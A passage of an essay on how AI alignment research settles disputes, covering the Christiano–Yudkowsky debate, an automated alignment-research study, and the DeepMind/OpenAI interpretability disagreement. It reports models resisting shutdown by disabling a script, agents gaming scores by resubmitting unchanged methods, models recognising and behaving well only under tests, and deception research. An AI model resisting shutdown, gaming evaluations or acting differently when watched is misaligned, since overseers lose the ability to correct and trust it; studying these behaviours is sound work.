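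He compares the situation to two mathematicians with different hunches about a theorem. Both may have good intuitions from years of proving similar theorems, but the way to settle the question is to write a proof. The advice is sensible, and Yudkowsky could have set out many of his arguments in more detail. But even very detailed arguments might not have settled much, because alignment researchers, unlike mathematicians, have no agreed standard for what counts as a proof.

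*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, written for LessWrong's review of posts from 2022, calls the two camps "Prosers" and "Poets". One contributor to the discussion there thinks the real disagreement is over whether people will stop advancing AI once it can do research by itself. Both camps can accept that AI will improve gradually up to that point. Christiano's plans then need people to keep using systems of roughly that ability for a while, which the Poets doubt anyone will manage to do.

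### Can experiments on present systems tell us about stronger ones?

Yudkowsky argues that alignment methods must work where failure would be fatal, and that tests where failure is harmless are too different to be strong evidence that they will. A weak system whose goals differ from its developers' may behave well only because it would lose a conflict with them. A system that understands its situation may behave well because its developers would retrain it if it didn't. In both cases the good behaviour could end once the system is strong enough. Yudkowsky also expects abilities to grow quickly at some point, so that several safety measures might fail together.

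He often compares AI training with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, but it produced people who want other things, such as sex and good food. For a long time the difference hardly showed. Once people were clever enough to invent contraception, many had few children or none. An observer who had watched only the earlier humans might have concluded that they wanted to reproduce as much as possible.

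A theory can sometimes predict this kind of break when the data alone can't. In the 1950s and 1960s, economists fitted a curve to inflation and unemployment figures and found that higher inflation seemed to go with lower unemployment. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued from theory that the relationship would not last, and they were right. This is a good reason not to dismiss theory just because a trend has held so far. But their theory made a definite prediction that other economists could check within a few years.

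Christiano replies that developers train systems continuously as their abilities grow, so each system can be tested with methods that worked on a slightly weaker one. He says nobody plans to test a weak system and then suddenly switch on a very strong one. He thinks breeding is a better comparison than natural selection, because breeders choose the traits they want. He thinks people bred for friendliness would probably be friendly throughout the present range of human ability, though they might stop being friendly at some level far beyond it.

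Gradual progress is only reassuring if researchers notice when a method stops working. As an invented example, suppose that ten independent steps separate today's systems from dangerous ones, and that a method has a 5% chance of failing at each step. If researchers never notice a failure, the method has only about a 60% chance of working through all ten steps. If they notice and repair nine out of ten failures, the chance that no failure goes unnoticed rises to about 95%. Christiano and Yudkowsky could therefore agree that AI will improve in small steps and still disagree about the danger, because Yudkowsky expects the important failures to go unnoticed.

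Some researchers hope to reveal hidden failures by training and testing AI systems in artificial worlds that differ slightly from the real one. A developer could plant a fake security hole and see whether the system tries to escape through it. The result would be strong evidence if the system couldn't tell the trap from a real opportunity, but a stronger system may be better at telling the difference. The imaginary researcher Ruth discounted a perfect test result for the same reason.

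Yudkowsky had argued that an AI system able to fool its developers would hide other problems too. Christiano accepts this, but thinks researchers can also study this kind of deception directly, before it becomes dangerous. He argues that if they solve it, they will be able to see the other problems.

### The charge that the theory is untestable

By 2025 MIRI had turned much of its attention to AI policy and warning the public. It published a research agenda on governance and announced *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares meant for as wide an audience as possible. Campaigning against building advanced AI is consistent with thinking that only a proper theory would make it safe and that nobody will finish one in time, so this change doesn't mean that MIRI had come to agree with Christiano. Someone who had lost faith in theory might also campaign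 against building it.

Tamay Besiroglu, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, who founded the AI company Mechanize, published a criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They say that predictions about a hostile superintelligence are credible only if they follow from a theory that has evidence behind it. They don't demand an actual hostile superintelligence as evidence, but they call the theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts nothing testable about earlier systems.

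The same problem came up when earlier language models gave sensible answers to simple moral questions. Some people took this as evidence against MIRI's pessimism. People sympathetic to MIRI replied that they had expected those answers too, because they had never thought the difficulty lay in getting a model to say the right thing. If so, the answers were about equally likely on both views and should hardly have changed anyone's mind. But the reply is less convincing when someone makes it after seeing the result. People also have no chance to discover that a theory is wrong if it is compatible with every result before the catastrophe.

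Evidence for parts of a theory about future systems can support the theory before those systems exist. An engineer can calculate the load that would make a bridge collapse without making it collapse, because other people have tested steel and concrete. Researchers can already study parts of the pessimists' argument, including whether training gives systems goals that nobody intended, whether systems with very different goals seek some of the same things, and whether systems behave differently when their inputs suggest that no one is watching.

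This answers the charge that no evidence could bear on the theory. It helps MIRI much less in its argument with Christiano, because he accepts many parts of the theory. If an experimenter finds a model deceiving its developers, MIRI and Christiano can both say they expected something like it. They disagree about how alignment methods will perform as systems become much stronger. Engineers also know how to combine their measurements into a prediction about a whole bridge, using methods they have checked on many bridges. Nobody has a comparably tested way to combine findings about deception and goals into a prediction about superintelligence.

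The optimists also lack decisive evidence. They often say that developers will make AI safe by testing and improving it, as they have with other technologies. That is a fair starting point, and present systems mostly behave well enough to support it, but no one has yet tested this approach on systems that could overpower people. Each side tends to think that the other has to prove its case, so neither changes its view much while the evidence is inconclusive.

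The critics from Mechanize also find it suspicious that pessimists reach the same conclusion from such different arguments. This could be a sign of motivated reasoning, but it could also be normal in a young field, since people who correctly expected rapid progress in AI had very different ideas about how it would happen. It is probably best to assess each argument separately and not treat the number of arguments as evidence either way.

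### Choosing a method for each problem

The alignment researcher Adam Shimi thinks it is a mistake to look for one method that suits every problem. He criticizes philosophers of science, including Kuhn and Feyerabend, for seeking a few general rules and treating physics as typical. Physicists fitting a formula to data often guess that it will be simple and smooth, such as a constant or an exponential, and they are often right. Shimi points out that their success depends on the nature of what they study as well as on their skill. The same guess would probably work badly for describing what a large neural network learns or how a society changes. He wants a collection of methods, with descriptions of when each one works.

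On Shimi's view, researchers needn't choose between theory and experiment for alignment as a whole. They could use experiments to test whether a monitor catches a certain kind of lie, and mathematics to check whether a definition of an aligned agent is consistent. This is right, but researchers have to know their circumstances before they can choose a method. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether future systems will be similar enough to present ones for experiments to work, so Shimi's advice would lead them to different methods.

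The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay on using AI systems to do alignment research, discusses what makes some research easy to check. Most people evaluate research partly by its *output*, which means reading the argument or repeating the experiment, and partly by the *process* that produced it. For example, someone who can't follow a string theory textbook may still trust it because capable professors wrote it and had no reason to mislead anyone.

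Process matters more when the output is hard to judge. A researcher usually has good grounds to think that her colleagues are trying to do good work, but she may have much less reason to think this about an AI system, which may have learned to produce whatever its evaluators like. She could study how honestly it behaves on questions with known answers, or try to examine its internal workings. But she has to assume that it will behave similarly on the questions she can't check, so she faces a smaller version of the dispute about present and future systems.

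Carlsmith thinks that outputs are easiest to check when there is a number to improve, such as how often a model gives in to a user's false belief. Ordinary experimental science, where he places a lot of alignment research, is harder to check because people have to decide whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. Scientists have still done well at this, since they can make predictions, run further experiments and often use mathematics.

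People have to judge *conceptual* research without experiments or formal proofs. Examples include deciding which dangers to prepare for and judging a plan for systems that don't exist yet. They can only think and argue about such questions, and Carlsmith notes that this has left philosophers and political thinkers with a lot of lasting disagreement. Alignment experts also disagree about which existing work is good. A company that wanted an AI system to do conceptual research as well as the best human experts would first have to decide whose opinion to accept about who those experts are.

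The boundary between conceptual and experimental questions can move. Discussions of deceptive AI used to be almost entirely conceptual, but researchers can now test some of the claims experimentally. Mathematical theory is easier to check than conceptual work in one respect, because people can verify a proof, though they can't verify in the same way that its definitions describe the systems that matter.

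None of this shows that experimental work is more valuable. Carlsmith says some people consider conceptual work almost the only kind that matters, while others consider it irrelevant. Christiano defends experiments but also thinks researchers on many alignment projects avoid the key difficulties because they prefer problems they can make progress on.

Carlsmith suggests automating experimental alignment research first, then using it to improve how people check conceptual research. For example, AI systems could run many experiments on whether debate helps a weak judge reach the truth. A theorist might object that these experiments still use present systems. But Carlsmith's immediate aim is a system that does research about as well as the best people, which is a smaller step from present systems than aligning a superintelligence. His plan is more promising if, as Christiano hopes, people can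 stop at roughly that level of capability for long enough to use such a system.

### Ten failures with a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried to automate part of this work. They used Claude Opus 4.8, made by Anthropic, where Kirchner works and Chen was a fellow. Each team of five AI agents searched for training methods that would reduce one of ten failures in a small language model. The failures included deception, flattery, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and power-seeking.

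The agents read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and used the score to choose what to try next. For each failure they had three to five benchmarks (standard tests), and each benchmark measured how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

fraction closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 60% to 80% closed half of the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions across benchmarks, so a method that brought no improvement on one benchmark scored zero overall. The evaluators also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

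The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a benchmark that the agents never saw. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the result didn't generalise, so the variety of tests seems to have mattered.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The participants had up to eight hours to develop each idea, and the ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after the agents had searched for an average of 6.4 hours.

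Chen and colleagues say that this is not a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test their ideas and improve them. This was a serious handicap because one flaw that a quick trial would have revealed could reduce an otherwise good idea's score to zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of its lead was probably luck. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by two points, the highest score would be about five points too high. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading companies might have done better than the people they recruited.

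In a second, fairer comparison, 30 searches started from the human ideas, and in 30 others the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. This suggests that an expert's starting idea adds little on problems of this kind, but it doesn't show that the agents could do without human research, because the agents in both groups began by reading the published work.

The study gives some support to Christiano's 2022 prediction that AI systems would help with alignment research before they became catastrophically dangerous. It is weaker evidence about whether such systems will help with the problems that worry Yudkowsky. People already knew about the ten failures and could measure them, and companies have commercial reasons to fix many of them. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and that new or rare failures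 may have no benchmark at all. Both sides of the older dispute could have expected the agents to succeed in this study.

Chen and colleagues also detected agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score by chance. A monitor could recognise this because the rules were clear. In conceptual research, it may be much harder to tell whether a system is misleading its evaluators or has made a mistake.

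Two teams with different methods for reducing flattery can now compete on the same models with the same budget, and people who distrust one benchmark can add another. There is no similar contest for much of the work MIRI considered most important. Its researchers tried to find a mathematical formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but would not try to cause the shutdown itself. They failed, and Yudkowsky took this as a sign that the approach was unworkable. Christiano thinks the failure shows very little, because few people had worked on the problem and MIRI would also have failed at most problems that established fields solve routinely. To settle what the failure shows, Yudkowsky and Christiano would first have to agree on how much a capable group should have achieved.

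## The dispute over full or partial understanding of neural networks

Christiano and Yudkowsky wanted to align different kinds of AI system, which made their disagreement hard to test. The researchers in a more recent dispute study the same kind of networks, often with the same tools. On 1 December 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. Nanda (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that his team now picks problems that matter for AGI going well. It judges its work by proxy tasks, measurable tasks on current models that stand in for those problems. Four days later, an OpenAI researcher, writing in a personal capacity, defended the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*.

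The two sides share nearly all their evidence. Neel Nanda commented on a draft of the OpenAI researcher's post, and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic commented on drafts of both posts. Nanda and Lindsey had also co-written *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with David Bau of Northeastern University, who later answered the DeepMind post with a defence of curiosity. The disagreement extends beyond the two posts, since the experts whom O'Brien and colleagues surveyed were sharply divided over circuit analysis.

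### Looking inside a network

When a language model processes a word, each layer produces a list of numbers, called its *activations*. A *feature* is a concept, such as "this text is in French", that the network represents in its activations, usually as a direction in the space of possible activations. A *circuit* is a set of the network's parts and connections that carries out one computation.

Researchers can look for a concept with a *linear probe*. They collect activations from labelled examples, say of harmful and harmless requests, and find the weighted sum of activation values that best separates the two groups. They can also change a model's behaviour by adding or subtracting a direction, called a *steering vector*, in its activations.

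A probe finds only concepts that someone thought to label. Researchers designed the *sparse autoencoder* to find concepts without labels. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

activation ≈ strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + … (with nearly all the strengths at zero)

Researchers hope that each dictionary entry corresponds to one concept. They can easily measure how closely a sum of entries matches the original activation and how many entries it uses. But nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to check the dictionary against.

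### Autoencoders against simpler methods

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. At first it tried to reduce their reconstruction error, but it now thinks this taught it little, because nobody could say what a slightly smaller error meant. The team later asked whether autoencoders let people do anything useful that simpler methods didn't.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, tried this on the safety task of detecting harmful requests. They expected probes that used autoencoders to work better on unfamiliar prompts than ordinary linear probes. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in the activations, so it may learn accidental patterns in the training examples. A probe restricted to a few of the autoencoder's dictionary entries should be more likely to detect the concept itself.

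The researchers trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets. Some of the harmful prompts contained *jailbreaks*, text that tricks a model into complying. The test set used different jailbreaks from the training set and included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single entry from an autoencoder's dictionary couldn't fit its training data. With about 20 entries, a probe did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

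Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was slightly unfair to autoencoders. The harmful and harmless training prompts came from different sources and differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with brackets, so the linear probes might have learned to detect brackets. The researchers noticed the differences with the help of an autoencoder and removed them. They think they could have found the problem without an autoencoder, given more time.

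They also consider two explanations for the result. An autoencoder may be bad at finding a concept that the model has. Or the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the linear probe succeeded by combining many other concepts, and the dictionary's lack of one isn't a flaw. Which explanation is right matters for understanding the model but not for detecting harmful requests, because the linear probe can be used either way. In a further test, linear probes did worse on the autoencoders' reconstructions than on the original activations. The reconstructions had therefore probably lost relevant information, which counts somewhat against the autoencoders.

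In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on many datasets and reached a similar conclusion. They point out that earlier successes, such as removing bias from a classifier, each came from a single example and were not always compared carefully with simpler methods. In their own tests, autoencoders sometimes did best on an individual dataset, but adding them to a combination of simpler methods brought no consistent gain. Autoencoders also seemed good at spotting poor-quality data, but simple methods turned out to do about as well.

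*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers tried hard to find a strong alternative. They had wanted autoencoders to perform better, so prejudice against the technique is an unlikely explanation. The two studies aren't fully independent, though, because Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both.

The DeepMind team's favourite example comes from Anthropic, which ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release and found no misaligned behaviour. The model had become much better at recognising tests, as the imaginary researcher Ruth suspected when she saw a perfect result. Lindsey's team took two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a conversation with a real user, and used the difference between the model's activations on them as a steering vector. Subtracting this vector made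 the model misbehave about 8% of the time, and autoencoders did no better than this single pair of prompts.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* mentions another possible explanation. The vector might contain something related to misalignment, so that subtracting it caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Nanda's team doubts this but says researchers need to check. A fuller understanding of the vector would settle the question, so even this example gives the ambitious side an argument.

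### Known and unknown concepts

Autoencoders have done better when researchers didn't know what to look for. In a project that the DeepMind team supervised, two researchers studying how models invent facts came across dictionary entries that seemed to indicate whether a model had any information about a person or thing. They could steer with these entries to make the model invent an answer, or say it didn't know the answer to a simple question.

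In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that sparse autoencoders may be a poor way to act on known concepts but are especially good for discovering unknown ones. They think this difference explains the conflicting results. Nanda had already said much the same in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the day after his team's announcement.

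Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic doubt in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They made artificial data from known features so that they could check whether the dictionaries recovered them. According to the paper's conference abstract, three of the four leading designs they tested recovered only 7–9% of the features, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. A dictionary can therefore account for most of the variation without finding most of the features that produced it.

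This supports the DeepMind team's complaint that researchers paid too much attention to reconstruction. But Korznikov and colleagues discovered the problem by measuring understanding directly, without a practical task. Their method therefore also supports the ambitious side's claim that researchers can tell whether they are making progress. (Real networks may differ from the artificial data, where the true features are known.)

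### Smaller circuits

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* relies mainly on different evidence. In 2022 researchers traced how a language model completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Their circuit contained over two dozen *attention heads*, which move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, making more than 1,500 in total, and the researchers didn't try to explain the network's other main type of component. The OpenAI team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. A person can often understand one of these *sparse circuits* fully in a day.

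To check a circuit, the team replaces everything outside it with average values. If the model still performs the task, the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour. The averages come from the model's whole range of training text, which makes the test slightly stricter than one that uses only text resembling the task.

The OpenAI researcher admits that the results are not directly comparable with those from 2022. The earlier researchers explained an existing model, while the OpenAI team trained new models with most of their connections set to zero to make the circuits simple. The researcher guesses that the approach can be extended to existing models. Neurons picked at random from the new models are also much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest interpretability tests that the researcher knows.

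### The two arguments

The DeepMind team's main goal is for AGI to go well. It wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five. It argues that researchers easily fool themselves, so they make faster progress for the same effort when they get regular feedback from objective tasks.

The next premise is that complete reverse-engineering remains far out of reach. Larger autoencoders keep finding concepts that smaller ones missed. When researchers disable one part of a network to see what it does, other parts may compensate and hide the effect. But partial understanding has already proved useful, and people who have spent years studying networks have skills that other safety researchers often lack. The team concludes that an additional interpretability researcher will probably do more good with pragmatic work, but it doesn't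 say that ambitious work should stop.

Sometimes the team didn't need to look inside the model at all. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The team read the model's chain of thought, which suggested that the model was confused by conflicting instructions. When the team added that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. (Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification.)

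The OpenAI researcher starts with questions that a model's behaviour can't settle, such as whether it is scheming. The post compares two ways of fixing a computer program. A programmer can print a few values on each run and learn a little each time, or use a debugger to examine the program directly, which may reveal several wrong assumptions at once.

The argument also assumes that AGI will probably look very different from current models, so researchers need to understand why an alignment method works to tell which changes might break it. The researcher argues that there are good measures of progress, and that lessons from small models can apply to larger ones. For example, an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, would help researchers make an interpretable GPT-2. The researcher admits that full understanding may be impossible but thinks the payoff would justify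 the attempt.

A commenter on the post doubted that "full understanding" could mean anything achievable. No person can hold all the detail of a large model in her head. Even with unlimited time to answer each question, she would still have to show that nothing hidden elsewhere in the network makes her answer wrong. If a well-supported answer is enough, the goal sounds much like the pragmatic one. This is a strong objection to the word "full", but it gives little reason to abandon the research, most of which the commenter wanted to continue.

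### Where the premises differ

| Question | DeepMind team | OpenAI researcher | Kind of premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone fully explain a large model today? | No | No | Shared fact |
| Does research need measurable feedback? | Yes, mainly from useful tasks | Yes, mainly from tests of explanations | Partly shared; a different standard of fruitfulness |
| Will the first dangerous systems resemble present models? | Probably, if they arrive soon | Probably not | Forecast |
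| Do lessons from tiny models carry over? | Too often not | Probably | Forecast |
| Should a likely, early gain count for more than a long shot? | Usually | Not when the payoff is this large | Weight on tractability against scope |
| Who should do the work? | People should use their particular skills and access | No stated view | Comparative advantage |

The autoencoder experiments hardly affect this table, because the OpenAI researcher doesn't claim that autoencoders beat simple probes. The forecasts matter much more. Suppose two people agree that a pragmatic project has a 60% chance of producing a method worth 1 unit if dangerous systems resemble present ones, and is worth nothing otherwise. They also agree that an ambitious project has a 3% chance of producing an understanding worth 10 units, whatever those systems are like. With these invented numbers, the ambitious project is worth 0.3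 units on average, so the pragmatic one is better only if dangerous systems are more than 50% likely to resemble present ones.

The DeepMind team replies that much of what interpretability researchers learn doesn't transfer well either. If the ambitious result had only a 50% chance of transferring to unfamiliar systems, the threshold in the example would fall to about 33%.

The disagreement about tiny models is probably the easiest to test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* excludes models such as GPT-2 Small from its list of good places to explore, because researchers may end up studying quirks that larger models don't share. The OpenAI researcher hopes small models will reveal patterns that recur in larger ones. Until someone finds such patterns, much of the promise of sparse circuits is what McMullin would call untested fertility.

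The disagreement over scope is harder to test. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* points out that ambitious work might one day guarantee that an AI system honestly reports its beliefs, and asks what pragmatic work could offer on that scale. Nanda accepts that interpretability won't solve safety by itself, but hopes it can help, for example by showing whether a model that put a security hole in important code was scheming or just confused.

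Comparative advantage explains some differences in method between people who otherwise agree. Lindsey uses objective tasks to check a finding at the end but doesn't find them very helpful along the way. One project he supervised began with the question "What is the Assistant?" and ran for a month or two without a clear goal. The researchers then found a direction that seemed to represent the model's usual helpful character, and they could ask whether strengthening it made the model harder to trick. The DeepMind team considers this approach reasonable for Lindsey's group because it has good judgement and early access to new models. The team advises most other researchers to explore for no more than about two weeks before looking for a task that tests what they have found.

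### Principled work and small improvements

In a comment on the DeepMind post, Richard Ngo, who had debated Yudkowsky in 2021, objected to choosing research by its expected impact within ten years. He thinks this steers people away from the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. He also complained that much of the AI safety field now aims only at small improvements and seems to have given up on solving alignment.

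Rohin Shah, who co-authored the DeepMind comparison of probes, replied that most progress comes from small improvements. He said chain-of-thought monitoring and similar work could prevent a catastrophe.

Ngo then made his complaint more precise by distinguishing work meant mainly to persuade politicians, engineering meant to make models more aligned, and attempts to discover something fundamental about intelligence. He wants more of the fundamental work, partly because researchers would know in advance whether it had succeeded. He worries that pragmatic interpretability will start as engineering and end up producing evidence for politicians. Shah noted that "engineering" in Ngo's sense includes much of what most people call science.

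Ngo and Shah still disagreed about whether many modest projects reliably reduce risk. Ngo thinks interpretability and agent foundations are nearly the only areas of AI safety that are robustly good, and is unsure whether much of the rest helps or harms. Shah agrees that any part of the field has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but expects the work overall to reduce risk substantially.

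Each had also misjudged the other. Shah had assumed that Ngo thought catastrophe was more likely than not, and was surprised to learn that he didn't. This made Ngo's position seem odder to Shah, because if success is neither nearly certain nor nearly hopeless, many ordinary improvements should make it more likely. Ngo accepted that "given up" had been too strong. The discussion corrected some mistakes about what each man believed, but it produced no new evidence about whether modest projects work.

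Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, also thinks people should do research that has no obvious use. Glassmakers in Venice made spectacles, which were useful immediately, and Galileo impressed the city's senators by showing them distant ships through a telescope. He then pointed it at the sky and discovered Jupiter's moons. A reader objected that Galileo wasn't just idly curious, because he hoped to learn something about Copernicus's theory. Bau agreed and revised the post.

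With that correction, the story fits the DeepMind team's advice fairly well, since the team also encourages people to explore and then test what they find. But it is another famous success, so it can't show how often curiosity produces nothing useful. Bau also has different aims. He wants to know what thinking is, and he considers it most important that people still understand the world once it is full of AI. Someone with those aims could agree with the DeepMind team about feedback and still choose different tasks.

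Another commenter pointed out that curiosity drove much of the research that led to today's powerful AI systems, so curious safety researchers could also do harm without meaning to.

### Do proxy tasks crowd out understanding?

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 essay, argues that if interpretability research is judged by practical results, researchers will gradually stop trying to understand models and pursue whatever improves their scores. Studying a model's internals takes extra work, and researchers who do it would have to compete with methods that skip it. Projects that scored well would survive even if nobody learned how the model works, and a project that revealed something important might end because it didn't beat a simple method.

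The essay's example is a technique in which one language model describes another's activations in words. The description may include reasoning that the activations don't contain, and researchers can't trace which part of the activations produced which part of the description. A company might still find the technique useful for a while, but it couldn't tell when a description was wrong.

*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a more sympathetic review of the DeepMind post, raises a related worry, Goodhart's law. The harder people try to improve a measure, the less reliable it becomes as a guide to what they wanted. The DeepMind team had given the same warning. A lie detector that catches only models that openly plan to lie could get an excellent score and still miss models that lie more carefully. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways a measure could mislead them, and to replace it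 if it does.

The DeepMind post also answers part of the essay's criticism in advance, because proxy tasks can test understanding. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked other researchers, who didn't know the goal, to find it. This was easier than it sounds, because the documents they could search included some obviously suspicious ones. Another test is to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour, as the DeepMind team did with Gemini.

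Such tasks make researchers less likely to accept useful numbers in place of understanding, but sometimes no good task exists yet. The DeepMind team says researchers should then usually wait for more capable models. Waiting is sensible if those models will arrive early enough to be studied safely. Someone who expects the important failures to appear suddenly has more reason to start now, even with poorer feedback.

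In one argument about proxies, a commenter preferred to study models that researchers had deliberately given the features they expect in future systems. For example, people can sometimes get a secret out of a current model by writing the first words of its answer, but a smarter model may recognise the trick. Researchers could test whether the method still works by teaching a model about the trick first. The commenter largely accepted the reply that such a model is good for testing a specific prediction but bad for open-ended exploration, because a discovery might only reflect how the researchers had built it.

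### What would change their minds

The clearest change of mind in this dispute came when the DeepMind team lost confidence in its own approach, before December 2025. Smith and colleagues didn't think their experiment alone justified the change, so they also relied on other groups' negative results and on how few clear successes such a popular technique had produced. The team's confidence in the ambitious aim isn't entirely clear. In a summary of a podcast interview with Nanda, Wiblin reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead", but according to the December post, more time and investment might still make it work.

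The autoencoder results from 2026 give neither side much reason to switch. Nanda already accepted that autoencoders are better for discovering unknown concepts than for detecting known ones, and the OpenAI researcher's case rests mainly on sparse circuits. Even *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, which discusses the negative results on probes, says it is reasonable to pursue a more ambitious version of autoencoders if someone has a promising idea.

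Smith and colleagues at DeepMind could imagine returning to autoencoder research if someone made significant progress on autoencoders' main flaws, or if they found an especially important and tractable direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that the DeepMind team would welcome even a very complicated method from ambitious research if it verifiably worked on an important proxy task.

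*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* names no result that would make its author abandon the agenda. It does describe what progress would look like, including better scores on stricter tests and perhaps an interpretable GPT-1, but sets no date for either. Without a deadline, a supporter can always ask for more time, as Feyerabend said of Lakatos's test. One commenter who favours ambitious work suggested counting an agenda as promising if it could lead somewhere with ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI systems.

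A useful test would be whether a pattern found in a small sparse model helps researchers predict a safety-relevant behaviour in a much larger one. Repeated success would weaken the DeepMind team's objection to tiny models, while repeated failure would give less reason to share the OpenAI researcher's hope of learning from them.

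## How a field can divide its work while it disagrees

Finding out whether lessons from small sparse models carry over to large ones could take years, and the DeepMind and OpenAI teams will presumably keep pursuing different agendas in the meantime. This may benefit the field, even if one of the teams is wrong. If every researcher worked on the most promising agenda and it failed, nobody would have started on an alternative.

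### Kitcher's chemists

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists trying to find the structure of a molecule. They can study it with X-rays or build models by guesswork. They all agree that X-rays give a single chemist the better chance, so they all use X-rays. But only model-building would have worked, so they still haven't found the structure.

Kitcher asks how a ruler who could assign chemists to methods should divide them. The answer depends on how much each extra person adds. In one version of the model, *n* people working on a method have this chance of success:

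chance of success = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here *p* is the chance that the method would succeed with unlimited people, and *k* measures how quickly it responds to extra work. The first person adds the most, and each later one adds less. Kitcher assumes, to keep the algebra short, that the two methods can't both succeed. If there are *N* people, and the better method has prospects p₁ and the other p₂, the ruler should split them whenever

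ln p₁ − ln p₂ < kN

Splitting therefore makes sense if the community is large, the methods respond quickly to extra work, or their prospects are similar.

Kitcher's chemists agree completely about which method is better, so the case for dividing the work doesn't depend on whether rational people can disagree about the same evidence. Even if the imaginary researchers Maya and Ruth came to share every opinion, the field might do better if they worked on different agendas. Kitcher adds that dividing the work makes sense only because each researcher belongs to a community. Someone who worked alone and wanted the truth would have little reason to pursue the theory she thought less likely.

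### Ten researchers and two agendas

Suppose ten researchers each choose between two agendas, A and B. If *n* researchers work on an agenda, its probability of success is 0.5 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ) for A and 0.3 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ) for B. These invented numbers give A a 50% chance of being workable and B a 30% chance. If an agenda is workable, each additional researcher reduces the chance of missing the solution by 30%. The last column assumes that the two agendas succeed or fail independently.

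| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 48.6% | 0% | 48.6% |
| 9 | 1 | 48.0% | 9.0% | 52.7% |
| 7 | 3 | 45.9% | 19.7% | 56.5% |
| 6 | 4 | 44.1% | 22.8% | 56.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 41.6% | 25.0% | 56.2% |

The best split puts six researchers on A and four on B, which raises the chance of success from about 49%, with all ten on A, to 57%. The tenth researcher on A adds only 0.6 percentage points to A's chances, but would have a 9% chance of success working alone on B. Moving that one researcher achieves about half of the possible gain, and the exact split makes little difference as long as B has a few people.

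The gain from splitting researchers between agendas depends heavily on whether the agendas fail for different reasons. Suppose B can work only if A can, perhaps because both depend on future AI systems reasoning in readable text. If both agendas are workable, the four researchers on B are as useful as they would have been on A. If only A is workable, their work doesn't help. Overall, the chance of success with six researchers on A and four on B is 46.8%, slightly lower than with all ten on A.

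| Relation between the agendas | Six on A, four on B | All ten on A |
|---|---|---|
| At most one is workable | 66.9% | 48.6% |
| Independent | 56.9% | 48.6% |
| B is workable only if A is | 46.8% | 48.6% |

In this example, splitting the researchers six and four is still worthwhile unless A would be workable in more than about 91% of the cases where B is. So a fairly strong connection between two agendas can remove most of the benefit of splitting, but not all of it.

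The number of agendas in a field is a poor measure of how well it has spread its risk. Arb Research counted roughly 70, but many of them assume that results from present neural networks will apply to much stronger systems. If Yudkowsky is right to doubt this, nearly all the agendas that assume it could fail together. Someone who thinks agent theory is less promising than any of these could still want a few more people working on it, because it would probably fail for other reasons.

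### Credit as a reason to spread out

No central authority assigns alignment researchers to agendas. If each researcher in the example considers only which agenda she is more likely to succeed at alone, all ten will choose A, because it gives her a 15% chance and the other gives her 9%.

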